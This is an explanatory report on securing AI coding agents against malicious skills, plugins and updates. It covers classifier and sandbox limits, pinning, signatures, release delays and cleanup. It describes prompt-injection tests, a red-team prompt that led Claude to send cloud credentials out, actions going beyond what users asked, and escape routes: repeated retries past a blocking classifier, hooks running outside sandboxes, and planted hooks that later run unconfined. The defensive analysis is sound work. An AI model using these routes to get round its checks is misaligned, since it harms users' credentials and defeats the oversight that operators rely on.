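In auto mode, Claude Code automatically allows some actions, such as reading files and editing files inside the project. A language model classifier reviews most other actions, including terminal commands. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not web pages, file contents or command output, where an attacker's text usually is. In the design Anthropic described in March, a fast first stage allows or flags each action, and a slower second stage reasons about the flagged ones. A separate check looks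 for injected instructions in what the agent reads and warns the agent about them.

By default, the classifier blocks commands that download and run code, which the README attacks rely on. It allows the agent to install dependencies already listed in the project's files, which spares developers many pointless interruptions. However, a malicious new release of a listed package could pass, because the install command looks exactly like a normal one.

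Anthropic has published error rates from several tests.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by agents that Anthropic's staff were using | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had asked for | Allowed 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Allowed 5.7% |
| The dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | Allowed 11% |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, after Anthropic had improved the classifier | Allowed 7% |

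The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up" some proposed changes, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip all checks, but "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

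The classifier did much better than the testers. It blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked six that it allowed. Of the other 247 commands, both blocked 137 and both missed 110. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because people may choose manual approval for riskier work, and a language model judged how serious the harm was.

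Anthropic also commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt injections ten times each. None succeeded against the three Claude models tested in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Auto-review, a similar mode in OpenAI's Codex. But only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models with no permission checks, so nearly all of the protection came from the models. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

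None of these tests gives a separate rate for malicious packages, skills or updates. The PowerPoint attack suggests that rate could be worse, because when a script comes with a skill, the classifier may receive little more than the command that runs it, in this case file_backup.py. The classifier can examine a script the agent writes itself, since the agent's own commands contain the code.

The classifier can also fail when the dangerous request comes from the user. In a February 2026 exercise described by Anthropic, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Among routine setup steps, the prompt hid an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did this in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concludes that a classifier has nothing unusual to detect when the instruction comes from the user, and that only limits on file and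 network access would have worked.

### When nobody is there to answer

Suppose an agent is preparing a company's price lists unattended at three in the morning and finds a new version of one of its skills. It could finish the job with the old version and queue the update for a person to review in the morning. It could refuse all updates during unattended runs, so somebody has to install them at another time. Or it could install the update only if an administrator has already approved that exact version.

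Queuing updates for confirmation suits most cases, because the old version worked the night before and a few hours' delay rarely matters. Refusing updates is simpler, but people may then forget to update at all. Approving versions in advance lets an urgent fix be installed overnight, provided the harness checks the files as well as the version number, since the skill's author can reuse the same number for different files.

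When a script starts Claude Code without an interactive session, recent versions use manual mode and deny any action that would need approval. According to Anthropic, a developer can allow specific actions in advance or connect a program that answers the permission requests. Such a program could forward each request to a person, which would create a queue. A stricter mode, dontAsk, is meant for build systems and restricted environments. It runs only actions that need no approval or already have it, and it never waits for an answer.

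These settings control what the model can do, but not necessarily the updates that the harness installs by itself. An administrator who wants to approve every version also has to turn off automatic updates.

Unattended runs can also use auto mode, but its safeguard against repeated attempts is weaker there. In an interactive session, auto mode pauses after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total, and Claude Code asks the user instead. In March, an unattended run ended at that point. According to current documentation, Claude Code now blocks the action but lets the agent continue, which keeps a few false alarms from ending a long job. A manipulated agent could therefore keep trying variations of a command. If each attempt had an independent 11% chance of getting past the classifier, as in the experiment with the testers, the chance of at least one success would be about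 30% for three attempts and 90% for 20. Similar attempts are not independent, so the true figures are probably lower.

### Settings for updates

Agents differ in what they update by themselves and what users can change.

| Software | Default | What the user can change |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, installed with Anthropic's own installer | Downloads updates in the background and uses them from the next start | Turn updates off, or follow a "stable" channel that is about a week behind |
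| Claude Code, installed through Homebrew, WinGet or a Linux package manager | No automatic updates | Update when she chooses |
| Claude Code plugins | Automatic for most official marketplaces and for marketplaces added from the user's claude.ai account, off for all others | Turn updates on or off for each marketplace |
| Auggie, a coding agent from Augment Code | Updates all installed marketplaces in the background when an interactive session starts | Turn automatic updates on or off |

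The details about Claude Code itself come from Anthropic's setup guide, which covers the release channels in its section on releases. Augment Code says Auggie notifies users after a successful update, which is too late for them to refuse it. Codex, GitHub Copilot and editors based on VS Code can also update plugins or extensions automatically.

With automatic updates off, a Claude Code user can update plugins one at a time by opening a plugin's page and selecting "Update now". Anthropic's guide doesn't mention a list of changes to read first, so turning automatic updates off lets the user control when new code arrives but gives her little help in deciding whether to accept it.

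The settings can also interact in unexpected ways. *Install and Update Claude Code CLI*, an unofficial guide, warns that if a user installs a particular version of Claude Code, the updater will replace it at the next launch unless she turns updates off. She can do this by setting the environment variable DISABLE_AUTOUPDATER. That also stops plugin updates unless she sets a second variable to keep them, according to jaan-to's *Discover and Install Plugins*, another unofficial guide.

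A company can also set the lowest and highest versions of Claude Code that its staff may run. Anthropic says a copy outside this range exits at startup and tells the user to update using their company's own method. This keeps staff from using a genuine release that the company hasn't yet reviewed. It may not stop a tampered release, because the program checks its own version and an attacker could remove the check or run other code before it. The backdoor in Cursor's copy of the Claude Code extension ran before any of the genuine program did.

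### Whether asking is worth it

The main argument against prompts is that they leave the decision to someone who often can't judge it. Anthropic's engineers argue this about Claude Cowork, the company's agent for general office work. They say a user without technical training shouldn't have to decide whether a command that searches for files and deletes them is safe, so they confined the agent's code to a virtual machine instead. Developers are better able to read a command, but the experiment with the testers suggests that they often won't, and the command that installs a package doesn't show them the package's code.

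However, most of the evidence on approval fatigue concerns prompts for individual commands, which an agent can produce dozens of times a day. Update prompts would be rarer. A user with 20 plugins, each updated monthly, would get 20 a month, or fewer if the harness prompted only when an update added a hook, server or script. No published experiment tests whether people would read these prompts more carefully.

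A prompt can also help a user who doesn't understand it, because the update can't take effect until she answers. The malicious Cline release was the newest version for about eight hours, and Cursor's marketplace served the tampered Claude Code extension for about 11 hours. A user who waited until the next day to answer would have avoided both, although a fixed release delay would protect her without needing an answer. If the harness also records the exact version she approved and when, an investigator can later work out which machines received a malicious one, which may be impossible after a silent update.

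But waiting also delays security fixes. Anthropic's release notes didn't mention the Plugin4Shell fix, so a user who read them before deciding whether to update would have had little reason to hurry. A user with automatic updates on would have received the fix anyway.

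## Pinning, signatures and release delays

Users who accept an update will probably never read its files, so they need other evidence of whether the files are the ones somebody approved, who produced them and how, and whether anyone has had time to find a fault.

A hash can show whether files are the ones that were approved, but not whether they were safe. A signature or build attestation can show who produced the files and how, but a publisher who turns malicious can still sign malware, and so can someone who steals the publisher's key. A release delay helps only if someone finds the fault before the delay ends.

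### Checking a pin

Suppose a company has reviewed version 4.0.3 of the meeting-notes plugin and recorded its commit hash as the pin. To enforce it, the harness has to do the following each time it installs or updates the plugin:

1. Resolve the source. The harness takes the repository's address and the pin from the company's approved list, not from the repository itself.
2. Fetch the files into a temporary folder, without running anything in them.
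3. Compute the hash of what arrived.
4. Compare the full hash with the pin.
5. Refuse on a mismatch. The harness deletes the new files, keeps the old version and reports the problem. It must not fall back to the newest version.

In Plugin4Shell, the agents requested the right commit but skipped steps 3 and 4. According to Help Net Security, the flaw's discoverers point out that this check runs inside the agent, so no marketplace can guarantee it. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) describes an installer for agent instructions that does include the check, recomputing the hash of whatever it fetched and stopping if the hash is wrong.

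Another program can still change the files after installation. Ji and colleagues suggest checking skills before each use, and Seal, a specification by the blogger Samy, applies the same kind of check to plugins.

The record of approved hashes needs protection too. Malware that runs with the user's rights could change a plugin and then write the new hash into the record. The installer in *A Deterministic Control Plane* stamps its record using a secret key, but by default that key is on the same machine, where such malware can read it. The stamp catches accidental damage but not a capable attacker. A company could instead sign the record with a key that isn't stored on developers' machines. Seal keeps the record in the project's repository, where colleagues can see any change to it during code review.

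### Dependencies, tool descriptions and linked pages

A plugin's commit hash covers the files in its repository but not the packages those files fetch. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) tested the effect of pinning only the packages a project asks for directly, by simulating npm's choice of versions for a large sample of real projects over 12 months. Pinning left the projects with more outdated and vulnerable code. It also didn't reduce exposure to malicious updates in projects with 498 or more dependencies, and could increase it. About 26% of the GitHub repositories in the sample were that large.

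He and colleagues attribute this to how npm resolves dependencies. When several parts of a project need the same package, npm tries to find one version that works for all of them. A pin can make that impossible, in which case npm installs an extra copy, and that copy can bring in unpinned packages of its own.

A lock file avoids this by recording the exact version of every package, including indirect dependencies. But a package's author can't pass a lock file on to the people who install the package, so a package runner may still pick newer dependencies for an MCP server. Users can prevent this by installing the server once with their own lock file and starting that copy each time.

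He and colleagues also estimated that if 100 carefully chosen npm packages pinned their dependencies, malicious updates would spread nearly 30% less on average. The reduction could reach 75% if npm let packages pass on their entire set of pinned dependencies.

For skills, *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proposes a lock file that lists each skill's hash, the capabilities it declares and the exact versions of the skills it depends on. The same file can cover MCP tools.

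A remote MCP server is harder to pin because its code never reaches the user. Red Hat warns that pinning a server's web address fixes where the agent connects but not what the server returns. The harness could hash the name, description and input schema of every tool the user approved, compare the hashes at each connection, and ask for approval again if any had changed. This would catch an instruction to install something if it were added to a calendar tool's description, but not if the server put it in the tool's results.

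A harness could also store a hash of each linked page and refuse to use the page if it changed, but many pages change constantly for harmless reasons. It is usually simpler for the skill's author to put a copy of the page in the skill's folder, where the skill's hash covers it. If AIR's landing-page skill had included a copy, the agent would have kept reading the genuine Stitch documentation that the reviewers saw. When the copy becomes outdated, the author has to publish a new version of the skill, which gives a reviewer a chance to read the changes.

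### Signatures and build attestations

A pin works only for a version that somebody has already looked at. With a signature, the harness can check that the files in a version it has never seen haven't changed since the publisher signed them. The publisher creates two linked keys, keeps one private and gives the other, the public key, to users. She signs each release with the private key, and the harness checks the signature with the public key.

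A build attestation is a signed statement about how a file was built. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) summarises the main tools. With in-toto, each step in making the software leaves a signed record, so a user can check whether the expected steps produced the file. SLSA uses in-toto's format to describe builds. Sigstore replaces long-lived signing keys with short-lived ones tied to an existing identity, such as a build system's account, and records signatures in a public log.

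Red Hat's *Who really built that?* describes how these checks work together for an agent's identity document. The software verifies the signature, checks that the signer is the expected repository and build process, and confirms that the public log contains the signing event. It then reads details of the build, such as the source repository. The check on the signer's identity is essential because an attacker can easily get a valid signature for a file built in their own repository, and a program that checked only the signature would accept it.

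Signature and attestation checks can catch releases that bypass the publisher's normal process, but not malicious code that goes through it. Cline's unauthorised release lacked the attestation that earlier releases carried, so an installer that required one would have rejected it. The tampered Claude Code extension came from Cursor's cache. If Anthropic had signed the extension and the editor had checked the signature, the tampered file would have failed the check, because the attacker had no access to Anthropic's keys. But the malicious code in Amazon Q went through AWS's normal release process, so an attestation would have accurately described a build that contained the attacker's prompt.

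AWS's *Secure your npm and pip package updates in Amazon Linux* lists five attacks on packages between August 2025 and May 2026, and notes that several of the malicious releases had valid attestations.

### Signed skills and plugins

Signing is starting to become available for agent skills, giving them a partial equivalent of Sigstore or SLSA. According to *agent-supply-chain*, an integrity-checking skill in the public catalogue skills.sh, agent plugins and MCP servers have no equivalent. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on agent skills, recommends that authors sign their skills and that users pin exact versions.

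NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* explains how the company signs its own agent skills. The signature covers the skill's whole folder, including scripts and reference files, and strict verification fails if somebody adds a file afterwards. NVIDIA scans the skill, deals with the findings and writes a summary card before signing the exact folder it will publish. The company says that signing doesn't prove a skill is safe.

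To verify a skill, users need a certificate from NVIDIA, which the guide tells them to download from the company's skills repository on GitHub. An attacker who took over that repository could replace the certificate, and a skill signed to match the new one would then pass verification. Users who keep a certificate they downloaded earlier are safer. Users also have to run the verification command themselves or build it into their company's installation process.

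A common package format could make signing easier to adopt. GitHub, AWS, Microsoft, OpenAI and others published one in August 2026, according to Digital Magazin's *GitHub Agent Plugins 1.0*. The format puts skills and MCP servers into a package that different agents can read, so a publisher could in principle sign one package instead of a separate one for each agent.

### Old and frozen versions

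A signature doesn't show that a file is the newest version. Suppose version 4.0.3 of the meeting-notes plugin has a serious flaw and the author fixes it in 4.0.4. An attacker who controls the download server can keep offering 4.0.3, whose signature is still valid, and exploit the flaw.

The Update Framework (TUF), an open design for update systems, deals with this by dividing the work among four roles with separate keys (TUF, *Roles and metadata*).

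| Role | What it signs |
|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys that each role may use, and how many must sign |
| Targets | The hash and size of every file that users can download |
| Snapshot | The current version of each targets list |
| Timestamp | The hash of the current snapshot, with a short expiry date |

The updater downloads the timestamp first and follows the hashes from there to the file it needs. TUF's *Security* describes the attacks this protects against. In a rollback attack, the server offers something older than the user already has, and the updater rejects it. In a freeze attack, the server keeps sending the same old response. The timestamp soon expires, so the updater can detect that it may be missing updates, even if it can't get them. In a mix-and-match attack, the server combines files that were never current at the same time, such as a new plugin with an old, vulnerable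 dependency, and the updater uses the snapshot to detect the mismatch.

Separate keys also limit the damage from a theft. The timestamp must be re-signed so often that its key usually has to be on a server connected to the internet, where a thief is most likely to reach it. A thief with that key could hide updates from users but couldn't approve new files, such as a malicious plugin. The more powerful keys can stay offline, and TUF lets a project require signatures from several of them. If two maintainers must sign each release, stealing one maintainer's laptop isn't enough to approve a malicious release.

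TUF can't protect users from a publisher with enough valid keys who decides to release malware. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls the regularly renewed timestamp by far the most controversial part of TUF, because it addresses a narrow threat.

Agents can get stuck on old versions even without an attacker. In a bug report on Cursor's forum, */add-plugin GitHub imports can get stuck on stale plugin versions*, a user describes a plugin that stayed at an old commit while the marketplace showed a recent update. The user could neither upgrade the plugin nor permanently remove it. If the old version had contained a security flaw, the bug would have had the same effect as a freeze attack.

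### What a delay prevents

The formula for a compromised Moltbook page also applies to updates. If a bad release is live for *w* hours and each machine checks at a random time once every *p* hours, the share of machines that take it is min(1, *w*/*p*). With daily checks, a release that is live for eight hours reaches 33% of machines, and one that is live for 11 hours reaches 46%. Now suppose each machine ignores any version less than *d* hours old. A check then does harm only if it comes after the delay has passed and before somebody withdraws the release, so

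share of machines that take it = min(1, max(0, *w* − *d*)/*p*).

If the delay is at least as long as the bad release is live, the share is zero.

The table applies this to several real releases. Most of the times come from AWS's list, but the 18 minutes for Nx Console comes from Schneider's *Dependency cooldowns*. The two-hour delay is VS Code's current default for automatic extension updates. The other packages had no such delay, so the two-hour column is hypothetical for them.

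| Malicious release | Time live | Share reached with daily checks | With a two-hour delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nx Console, an editor extension | 18 minutes | 1% | 0% |
| TanStack, JavaScript libraries | 30 minutes | 2% | 0% |
| Bitwarden CLI, a password manager | 93 minutes | 6% | 0% |
| axios, a JavaScript library | 2–3 hours | 8–13% | 0–4% |
| Nx, a build tool | 4–5 hours | 17–21% | 8–13% |
| Cline 2.3.0 | 8 hours | 33% | 25% |
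| Claude Code extension | 11 hours | 46% | 38% |
| node-ipc, a JavaScript library | Under 24 hours | Up to 100% | Up to 92% |

AWS recommends a one-day delay because it would have brought every row to zero. But in a Datadog report that AWS cites, 54% of JavaScript applications installed at least one dependency within a day of its release.

Claude Code looks for plugin updates when it starts, and most people start it during working hours rather than at random times. The tampered Claude Code extension was live through most of the European working day and the American morning, so it could have reached more than 46% of the people who used Cursor that day with automatic updates on.

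The formula also assumes that nobody can install a bad release after its withdrawal. Cline at first only marked version 2.3.0 as deprecated, and the file was still on npm the next day. A machine with a one-day delay would have accepted 2.3.0 from 3:26 the next morning, but not the clean version 2.4.0 until 11:23. In between, the delay could have caused it to install the bad release, unless its package manager avoided deprecated versions. Skipping any version that was soon followed by a newer one would help, since the newer release probably fixed something. Developers of Dart's package manager have discussed doing this, according to *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026).

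### When waiting does not help

A delay is useful only if somebody finds the problem before the delay ends. AWS's list contains attacks that people caught within a day, and it covers only npm and PyPI. The malicious version of Amazon Q's extension stayed available for days. Nesbitt cites William Woodruff's analysis of ten supply-chain attacks, eight of which were live for less than a week. A seven-day delay would have stopped those eight but not necessarily the other two.

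If everyone waits to install new releases, researchers and automated scanners can still find malware, because they examine new packages without waiting for a victim. StepSecurity flagged the bad Cline release after 14 minutes. But waiting would prevent early discoveries by ordinary users, such as the one who found the malicious LiteLLM release after it crashed his computer. An attacker who knows about the delay can also make the malware wait before it does anything suspicious, which makes it harder to find by running it.

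Release delays work less well for skills than for packages. A malicious skill that JFrog reported in March was still on ClawHub in mid-May, so even a month's delay wouldn't have been enough. A delay also doesn't help when a web page that a skill relies on changes, because the skill has no new release to hold back.

Package managers also need the age of each release. npm and PyPI record when each version arrived, but software from a Git repository can have several dates. Nesbitt found that Dependabot, GitHub's tool for automatic dependency updates, measures the age of one kind of component from its commit date, so a version committed 100 days ago but released yesterday passes a seven-day delay. Many plugins also come from Git repositories, and whoever makes a commit can choose its date. A marketplace would therefore do better to record when it first detected each version.

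Until recently, few projects used delays. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot. Only 135 adopted its delay between July 2025 and April 2026, most often set to seven days. Of the 75 that adopted it purely for security, 43 did so because an automated checking tool warned them. This suggests that defaults matter more than advice. Dependabot has since made a three-day delay the default, and pnpm, an alternative to npm, turned its delay on by default in version 11.

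### Security fixes have to wait too

If a company waits seven days before installing any update, it remains vulnerable to a flaw in its coding agent for a week after the developer publishes a fix. During that week, an attacker can find the flaw by comparing the old version with the new one.

Most tools therefore have some way to let urgent fixes through. Nesbitt and AWS describe several.

| Tool | How a fix can skip the delay |
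|---|---|
| Dependabot | Security updates always skip it, and Dependabot also turns off any delay in pnpm or Yarn for them |
| Hex, for Elixir | Hex lifts the delay if the installed version carries a security advisory or its publisher has retired it |
| Cargo, for Rust (experimental) | The user names one exact version, and the lock file records her choice |
| npm, pip and Bundler | The user sets the delay to zero for one command |
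| pnpm and Yarn | The user lists packages that never have to wait |
| VS Code extensions | Manual updates skip it, as do all updates from Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI |

Hex's exception depends on a known problem with the user's current version, which an attacker can't create just by writing "urgent security fix" in the release notes. A permanent exception for a trusted publisher is much riskier. Attackers steal publishing accounts because users trust them, and the exception would let a malicious release from a stolen account skip the delay.

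Even a temporary exception to a release delay can let in more than the fix. AWS gives an example script that finds npm packages with known flaws and installs the latest version of each without the delay. If an attacker had published a malicious version an hour earlier, the script would install it. AWS's script for Python is safer because it installs the version named in the advisory.

Exceptions also miss unannounced fixes. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) examined Maven, the main package system for Java, and found 332 "silent" fixes, in which a release repaired a vulnerability without an announcement. In 271 of them, the fixed version came out before the US National Vulnerability Database listed the flaw. Until then, an exception based on public advisories would not have applied, and the fix would have been delayed like any ordinary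 update. Anthropic also fixed Plugin4Shell without an announcement.

However, a few days are a small part of the usual wait for a fix. In the same study, projects that didn't use Dependabot took a median of 110.6 days to adopt a fixed release. A project that switches from occasional manual updates to automatic ones with a three-day delay would normally get fixes much sooner, but someone who already updates within hours would get them days later. The consultancy Thoughtworks recommends a short review period for developer tools, with a faster path for verified urgent patches. The package data support this, and suggest that the first day of waiting prevents the most harm.

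### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for products with digital elements, including software. Under the rule on updates, reproduced in Prighter's *Annex I*, a product must, where applicable, install security updates automatically by default and within an appropriate time. It must also notify users of available updates, let them postpone updates temporarily, and give them an easy way to turn off automatic installation.

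The Act doesn't seem to rule out a short release delay. It requires manufacturers to make security updates available without delay, but gives users some control over when they install them. Recital 56, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, adds that consumer products should let users approve an update as the final step. It also says that the rules on automatic updates don't apply to components meant to be built into other products, or to products whose users wouldn't reasonably expect automatic updates, such as those for professional networks. A coding agent for companies might fall under the second exception, but an assistant for consumers probably wouldn't.

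Under Recital 57, manufacturers should provide security updates separately from new features where technically feasible. This would ease the conflict between fixing vulnerabilities quickly and delaying updates as a precaution. A small release that contains only a fix is quicker to review than one that also adds new tools, and there is a stronger case for letting it skip the delay.

The Act also requires manufacturers to report severe incidents, such as an attacker getting malicious code into the channel for security updates (Recital 68). According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, the reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026, and the full Act applies from 11 December 2027. Skill marketplaces may have fewer duties than the makers of agents, because a business that only provides an online marketplace for a product falls outside the Act's definitions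 of those it regulates (Recital 78).

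## Limiting what installed code can do, and removing it

If a malicious skill gets past the scan and the confirmation prompt and its code runs, the damage depends on which files the code can read, where it can send them, what it can change and how long it keeps running. The user determines most of this beforehand by choosing where the agent runs and what it can access from there.

### What each limit stops, and what it breaks

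If the agent runs in a separate user account or a virtual machine, malware that searches for browser passwords or cryptocurrency wallets finds none there, provided the user keeps them elsewhere. Accounts on one computer share its operating system, so a flaw in that system could let code cross from one account to another, whereas a virtual machine has its own operating system. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* says a dedicated virtual machine gives the strongest separation but takes the most work to set up. With either method, the agent can't use programs the user is already logged in to, and the user has to share or copy every file it needs.

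File limits can cover reading, writing or both. A limit on reading stops the theft of keys, but also breaks any tool that needs those keys to log in. A limit on writing stops malware from creating startup entries like those the tampered Claude Code extension planted, but it can interfere with tools that keep files outside the project. Anthropic gives npm and Terraform, a program for setting up cloud servers, as examples.

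A network allowlist lists the sites that code may contact. It can stop a small first program from downloading the main malware and stop stolen files from reaching the attacker's server. An attacker may still be able to use an allowed site that accepts uploads, and Anthropic warns that allowing all of github.com can let stolen data out. Claude Code's filter also relies on the site name a program gives and doesn't normally inspect encrypted traffic, so code may be able to name an allowed site and connect to a different one. In ordinary work, each new site needs approval, and most database drivers can't connect even to an allowed site because they ignore the proxy (a go-between program) that Claude Code uses to filter connections.

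Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them. Cline's forgotten npm token still worked eight days after the company revoked its marketplace tokens; a one-hour token would have expired long before. But malware can use a token within seconds, so it is safer to keep the real one out of reach. Claude Code can give a command a placeholder instead of a key. When the command contacts an approved site, a proxy outside the sandbox replaces the placeholder with the real key. Malicious code can't copy the key, but it can still use the key on that site while it runs.

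This masking works only if the proxy can decrypt the traffic. On a Mac, Claude Code blocks a masked credential file altogether, so tools that log in with the file stop working. Keys that have to be on the machine where the agent's code runs should have few rights. For example, OpenAI has developers put a key there that can connect the machine to OpenAI's service but can't authorise any other request.

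Switching off install scripts, as npm 12 does by default, stops a malicious package from running code during installation, but the package's ordinary code can still run later. Packages that compile part of themselves during installation may not work until the user allows their scripts.

### Commands, extensions and the updater

A sandbox may confine only the commands that the model runs. The harness, its updater, and the hooks and MCP servers it starts then run outside the sandbox. A plugin's author can avoid such a sandbox by moving malicious code from a command into a hook.

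The table compares the built-in sandboxes that Claude Code and Codex use when running on the user's own computer. The Codex column is based on its documentation from mid-2026.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on by default | No | Yes |
| Commands the model runs, and programs they start | Confined | Confined |
| Built-in file tools | Outside, under permission rules | Confined |
| Hooks | Outside, with the user's full access | Blocked until the user trusts them, then probably outside |
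| Local MCP servers | Outside, with the user's full access | Outside, under separate controls |
| The agent program and its updater | Outside | Outside, judging by its source code |

Anthropic states that Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. The updater isn't a command the model runs, so it probably runs outside the sandbox, though Anthropic's list of what runs outside doesn't name it. OpenAI's *Sandbox* says that git, package managers and test runners inherit Codex's limits when the agent starts them, while OpenAI's *Permissions* leaves MCP servers and connectors to their own controls. Agent Safehouse's *OpenAI Codex CLI* (2026), a February analysis of the program's source code, found that the main Codex process runs unsandboxed. If that is still true, any updater inside that process also runs unsandboxed.

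Whether a package is confined therefore depends on what starts it. If Claude Code's model runs npm in the sandbox, the sandbox confines the package and any install script it is allowed to run. If Claude Code itself starts an MCP server through npx, the same code can reach everything the user's account can. A sandbox for commands would not have contained the malicious LiteLLM release if it had arrived through an MCP server in Claude Code.

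Codex partly makes up for this with a review of hooks. According to OpenAI's *Hooks*, Codex skips each hook in an installed plugin until the user has reviewed it, then records a hash and requires a new review if the hook changes. An automatic update therefore can't add a hook that runs before the user reviews it. But OpenAI describes the review as covering the hook's definition, which may be only a command that starts a script in the plugin's folder. It is unclear whether a change to that script alone would trigger a new review.

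The sandboxes also differ in what happens when they can't run. Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed on native Windows, and does the same elsewhere if a required component is missing, unless the user has configured it to stop instead. On a Mac, Codex refuses to run a command if it can't enforce the chosen limits. Claude Code may retry a failed command outside the sandbox. In manual mode it normally asks first, but a rule that already allows the command also approves the retry. A user who once chose "don't ask again" may therefore have unknowingly allowed certain commands to run outside the sandbox. A strict setting turns these retries off.

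A sandboxed command could also escape later by changing a file that the harness will run outside the sandbox. Claude Code blocks sandboxed commands from writing to its settings, skills, hooks and list of scheduled tasks, even inside the project folder. Codex makes its settings folder and the project's Git folder read-only, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

To confine hooks and MCP servers as well, the user has to run the whole agent inside a boundary. Anthropic's sandbox runtime, still a research preview, applies the same kind of limits to the entire Claude Code process. A container or virtual machine also works. The updater then runs inside the boundary too, so a malicious release of the agent can access only what the boundary allows. Anthropic's example container has a firewall that blocks unapproved connections. It also pins the version of Claude Code, so users have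 to update the pin themselves to get security fixes.

Code can still escape this confinement in a later session. Claude Code needs to write to its own configuration folder, so code inside the runtime could plant a hook there that would run unconfined if the user later started Claude Code without the runtime. Anthropic tells users to block writes to the files that could cause this.

When code runs also matters. Codex's cloud version first installs a project's dependencies, with network access and any secrets the user has configured. It then removes the secrets and starts the agent, by default without network access. This protects the secrets from a README that misleads the model, but not from a malicious install script, which would run during setup, while both the secrets and the network are available.

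### One skill on two machines

Suppose a skill for writing release notes includes a script that collects passwords and keys, uploads them to the attacker, and creates a daily task to repeat this. One developer runs her agent under her normal account with no sandbox. Another runs the whole agent in a virtual machine that holds a single project and can contact only the model's provider and GitHub. A proxy outside the machine holds her GitHub token.

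| The script can | Normal account | Confined virtual machine |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Every file her account can open, including SSH keys, cloud credentials, browser data and other projects | The project, including any passwords left in it, and the agent's own login |
| Send data to | Any server | The model's provider and GitHub |
| Use her GitHub access | From anywhere, with a copied token, until she revokes it | Only through the proxy, while the machine runs |
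| Leave behind | A scheduled task, new login keys, altered skills and startup files | The same kinds of change, until she deletes the machine, and altered project files that may outlast it |

The attacker could still steal the second developer's source code by uploading it to his own GitHub repository. A filter that checks only the site's name can't distinguish that repository from hers. The attacker could also steal the agent's login. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs in a container without its own sandbox, a malicious project can steal anything inside, including Codex's credentials.

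The script could get out of the virtual machine through the project. If it alters a build script that she later runs on her laptop, the attacker's code runs there with her full permissions. For this reason, OpenAI advises treating changes to build steps and package manager hooks as sensitive. She should read the changes before she copies the project out.

Claude Code's built-in sandbox with default settings would give a result between these two. The script could read SSH keys and cloud credentials, because Anthropic lets sandboxed commands read most of the computer by default and provides no ready-made list of credential files to block. The script couldn't write a startup entry in her home folder, and it would need approval to contact the attacker's server, but in the mode that skips permission checks, Claude Code allows that connection unless the user has set a strict allowlist. If the attacker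 put the same script in a plugin's hook, none of these limits would apply.

### Cleaning up after a malicious installation

Removing an extension from a marketplace does not delete installed copies. Users of the malicious skills.sh clones, for example, had to delete them by hand. The order of cleanup matters because malware that is still running can undo repairs or steal replacement keys.

1. Isolate the machine. The user disconnects it from every network, which cuts any remote connection and stops further uploads. She copies the agent's logs before she deletes anything.

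2. Stop scheduled tasks. She checks the agent's own task list, the operating system's scheduler and the startup entries. If she uses a hosted agent, she also checks its tasks in her account with the provider, using a clean device.

3. Remove the extension and any instruction files it altered. She deletes the skill or plugin from her personal folder and from every project that includes it, or a colleague's next download of the project will bring it back. She then compares AGENTS.md, saved memories, permission rules, hooks, server settings and her other skills with copies from before the installation. The other skills matter because a malicious one can overwrite them, as Orca's test did.

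4. Revoke sessions and keys. This includes every login, access token, SSH key and cloud key the code could have read, whether or not there is evidence that it did. She should do this from a clean device, and can start as soon as the infected machine is offline. New keys should stay off that machine until it is clean.

5. Check what somebody published with the old keys. She looks for unfamiliar package releases, commits and marketplace uploads since the day of the installation. She also looks for new access tokens, collaborators or changes to build settings, which could let the attacker back in.

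If the code ran unconfined, deleting the files the user finds may not be enough, because the code had the user's permissions and could have hidden a second startup entry among hundreds of legitimate ones. Reinstalling the operating system and restoring projects from a known good commit is safer than hunting for each change. A user whose agent ran in a virtual machine can delete the machine, but still has to check the project and replace any keys that were in the machine.

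Logs can narrow the search. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how the company's security staff use Codex's logs after a warning about unusual behaviour to tell an attack from a harmless mistake. The logs record the original request, the agent's actions and their results, the approvals and what the network filter blocked. According to OpenAI, Codex doesn't send these logs to a separate system by default, so a company has to set this up in advance. Logs kept only on the infected machine are weaker evidence, because malware with the user's rights may be able to edit them.

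Changing a password doesn't replace step 4. After a login, a service issues a session cookie or token and accepts it instead of the password. Only some services cancel these when the password changes. Agent Safehouse found that Codex can store a refresh token, which a program uses to get new access tokens without another login, in an ordinary file in the user's home folder. API keys and SSH keys usually keep working too, because they don't depend on the password. If the attacker has added his own SSH key to the machine, as the tampered Claude Code extension tried to do, he may not need any of the user's keys. And if the user types the new password on a machine that is still infected, the malware may steal it too.

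She also needs to confirm that each old credential has stopped working, because an attacker can publish with one that still works, as happened with Cline's npm token. If she finds a release she didn't make, she has to withdraw it and warn the people who installed it. They then need to check their own machines.
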